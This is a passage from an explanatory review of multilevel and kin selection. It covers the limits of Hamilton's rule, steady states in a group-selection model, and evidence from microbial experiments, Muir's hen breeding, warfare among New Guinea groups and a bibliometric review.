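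Kin selection with a fixed cost and benefit can't explain the results of the synergy game with b = 4, c = 1 and d = −2. At λ = 10, two populations can both have 50% cooperators on average and a relatedness of 0.16, but change in opposite directions. If a fifth of the groups have 90% cooperators and the rest have 40%, cooperation falls at a rate of 0.24. If a fifth have 10% and the rest have 60%, it rises at a rate of 0.20. With a fixed cost and benefit, Hamilton's rule would predict the same direction for both.

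The other objection, from Van Veelen, Luo and Simon, is that inclusive fitness cannot give the population's path over time, whereas solving a partial differential equation can. Hamilton's rule gives the direction of change at one moment, but the direction later on depends on relatedness at that later time. Relatedness depends on the variance across groups, which changes at a rate that depends on the skew of the distribution. The skew in turn changes at a rate that depends on finer details, and so on without end. The equation for u(t, x) avoids this problem by following the whole distribution.

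The direction of change in cooperation at one moment also does not show whether λ is above the threshold. In one earlier example, cooperation fell at first but persisted, and in another it rose at first but died out. Hamilton's rule correctly predicts the initial direction in both cases, but not the outcome.

Hamilton's rule can't identify the steady state either. In every steady state of the donation game, the two sides of the rule are equal, which gives

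r = c/[c + λ(b − c)]

At λ = 2 this is 0.2, whether the population has 75%, 50% or 25% cooperators. The Hölder exponent θ determines which of these levels the population reaches, but θ does not appear in the rule.

*Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* notes that relatedness is similarly hard to define in its model, because individuals never move between groups and selection at the two levels does not run on separate timescales.

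### Do the two sides disagree about what happens?

Supporters and critics of kin selection get the same condition for Traulsen and Nowak's model, and neither side in this exchange disputes the behaviour of Luo's. They disagree about whether kin selection can always produce the answer, and whether it explains anything once someone has adjusted it to fit.

Part of the confusion arises because biologists use more than one version of Hamilton's rule, as Birch and Okasha (2015) explain. If b and c are payoffs from a model, the rule can fail when payoffs are not additive. If b and c are regression coefficients fitted to the fitness of individuals in the population, the rule always holds, but b and c can change whenever the population does. Approximations for weak selection fall between these two versions. Schonmann and colleagues point out that one of these, the Taylor–Frank method, implicitly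 assumes linear payoffs.

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, objects that the regression version treats every model as if it were linear, which statisticians try hard to avoid. He also separates two ideas that the debate often merges. Kin selection is a process in which individuals meet relatives more often than they would by chance, while Hamilton's rule is a formula that may fail for a process that is kin selection and hold for one that isn't. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, adds terms to the rule to handle non-linear interactions.

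*Queller's separation condition explained and defended* (Birch and Marshall, 2014) defends the older position, arguing that inclusive fitness and the usual multilevel method have the same limits because both rest on the same statistical treatment of traits. This is convincing for the Price equation, which can't be used to predict its own future values either, but it doesn't apply to the differential equation, which describes the process itself. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) suggests using kin selection to identify the traits that selection ends up favouring, and multilevel selection to follow the process.

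### Bacteria and yeast

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, engineered two strains of *E. coli* to create a conflict between levels of selection. Producers, the cooperators, release a signalling molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic in all the cells around them. Non-producers respond to the molecule but don't make it, so they grow faster.

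The researchers grew separate cultures with different starting shares of producers, with the antibiotic present. The producers' share fell in every culture that contained both strains. But cultures with more producers grew much more, so the producers' share rose across all the cultures combined. This is the same reversal as in Sober and Wilson's numerical example.

To repeat the effect, they pooled the cultures, diluted the mixture until only a few cells founded each new culture, and let the bacteria grow again. Chance then makes the new cultures differ. If each culture starts from n random cells, relatedness is 1/n, so it is 0.5 with two founders and 0.1 with ten. With three founders and equal numbers of the two strains, one culture in eight begins with producers only. The experiment therefore supports the basic mechanism, but it can't test the role of θ because its groups merge and re-form,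 unlike those in the equation.

Another experiment relevant to the dispute over Hamilton's rule used *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose starving cells gather to form spores. Smith, Van Dyken and Zee (2010), in *A Generalization of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Microbial Cooperation*, measured how cooperative and cheating strains fared in mixtures of different proportions. As in the synergy example above, the effects were strongly non-additive, and selection depended on finer details of how the strains were distributed among groups, not on relatedness.

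The yeast experiments of Maclean and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concern the shape of the group payoff. Populations grew best with both producers and non-producers of invertase, partly because yeast uses sugar wastefully when it is plentiful. Non-producers lower the amount of enzyme, so sugar becomes available more slowly and the cells grow more per unit of sugar.

The yeast game may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) found that a producer keeps about 1% of the sugar it releases, and that this can be enough for rare producers to do better than non-producers, which makes it a Hawk–Dove game. The experiments also did not let populations compete and multiply, so they show which mixture is best for a group but not which would win.

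### Hens selected by the cage

In the breeding programme reported in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), William Muir chose which groups of hens would breed instead of letting the groups compete. Hens that lay many eggs when caged alone may lay poorly in a shared cage, because they peck and injure each other. Muir housed each cockerel's daughters together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed.

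| | Second generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the fourth generation, mortality in the shared cages was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. There were no unselected hens in shared cages for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from differences between years. But the change is large for two generations of breeding.

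Advocates of group selection often cite this experiment, but kin selection explains it equally well. Hens in a cage were sisters or half-sisters, so choosing a good cage also meant choosing the relatives of hens that harmed their neighbours least. The breeder also removed most of the conflict between levels of selection, because a hen that gained by pecking her cagemates contributed nothing to the next generation if her cage did badly. This corresponds to a very large λ.

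### Competition between human groups

Competition between groups can change a human population only if some groups disappear and others take their place. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated how often this happened in New Guinea from ethnographers' accounts of warfare. Among the Mae Enga, for example, 5 of 14 groups disappeared over about 50 years. Across the societies they studied, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared every 25-year generation. Most members of a defeated group survived, scattered and joined other groups.

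They concluded that a custom that helps groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives times of this order. If only groups without the custom die out, at 10% per generation, and copies of random surviving groups replace them, the custom takes about 44 generations, or 1,100 years, to go from 10% to 90% of groups. At an extinction rate of 31% per generation it takes about 350 years, and at 1.6% nearly 7,000. The calculation assumes the custom never decays inside a group, so these times are too short for a custom that individuals gain by breaking.

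The scattering of defeated groups also causes migration, which reduces the differences between groups. The size of these differences depends on whether traits are inherited culturally or genetically. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring nations and found that about 8% of the variation in survey answers about values and beliefs lay between nations, against about 0.5% of genetic variation. If we treat these shares as r, cooperation in the donation game rises only if λ(b − c)/c exceeds about 11.5 for cultural traits and about 200 for genetic ones. *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes that such calculations assume that every group competes equally with every other. If neighbouring groups compete more with each other, the thresholds are higher.

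The Price split also applies to cultural traits. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) uses it to analyse a simulation in which individuals harvest a renewable resource and copy each other's harvesting habits and rules. When everyone drew on one shared stock, both parts favoured unrestrained harvesting, and the population always collapsed. When the resource was local, the within-group part still favoured unrestrained harvesting, but the between-group part favoured restraint and outweighed it. The simulation shows how the split can locate the source of a change, but it isn't evidence about real societies.

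### How much evidence is there?

In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,950 articles to correct the belief that multilevel selection lacks empirical support. They found 280 studies that supported selection at more than one level, 180 in the laboratory and 100 in natural populations. The organisms ranged from viruses to humans. About nine in ten studies concerned groups of organisms, and the rest levels such as genes, cells or communities of several species.

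The count uses a broad definition of multilevel selection, which includes any case in which an individual's reproduction depends on the make-up of its group, even if no group ever reproduces or dies out. A study can therefore qualify without any cooperation or any conflict between levels of selection. The review shows that group effects on fitness are common and occur in many kinds of organism, but it can't show how strong they usually are or how often they overcome selection within groups. The figure of 280 out of 2,950 is not a success rate, because many articles on the subject are theoretical.

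None of the experiments or field studies above measured λ or θ, or compared a real distribution of groups with a steady-state density. The New Guinea estimates do give a rough value for Λ, the rate at which groups replace each other, but λ also depends on how strongly payoffs affect groups and individuals. The yeast experiments give the shape of G(x) for one game. θ would be much harder to measure, because it depends on the rarest, most cooperative groups.

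In his research statement, Luo suggests that biologists who study cooperation in microbes could use the urn model, and microbes seem the most practical choice. An experimenter could copy whole cultures at a controlled rate, without mixing them, and track the share of cooperators in each. The experimenter could then use the formula for relatedness in a steady state as a test, which doesn't require θ. In a donation game with λ(b − c)/c = 4, a fifth of the variation should lie between cultures, whatever the average level of cooperation.
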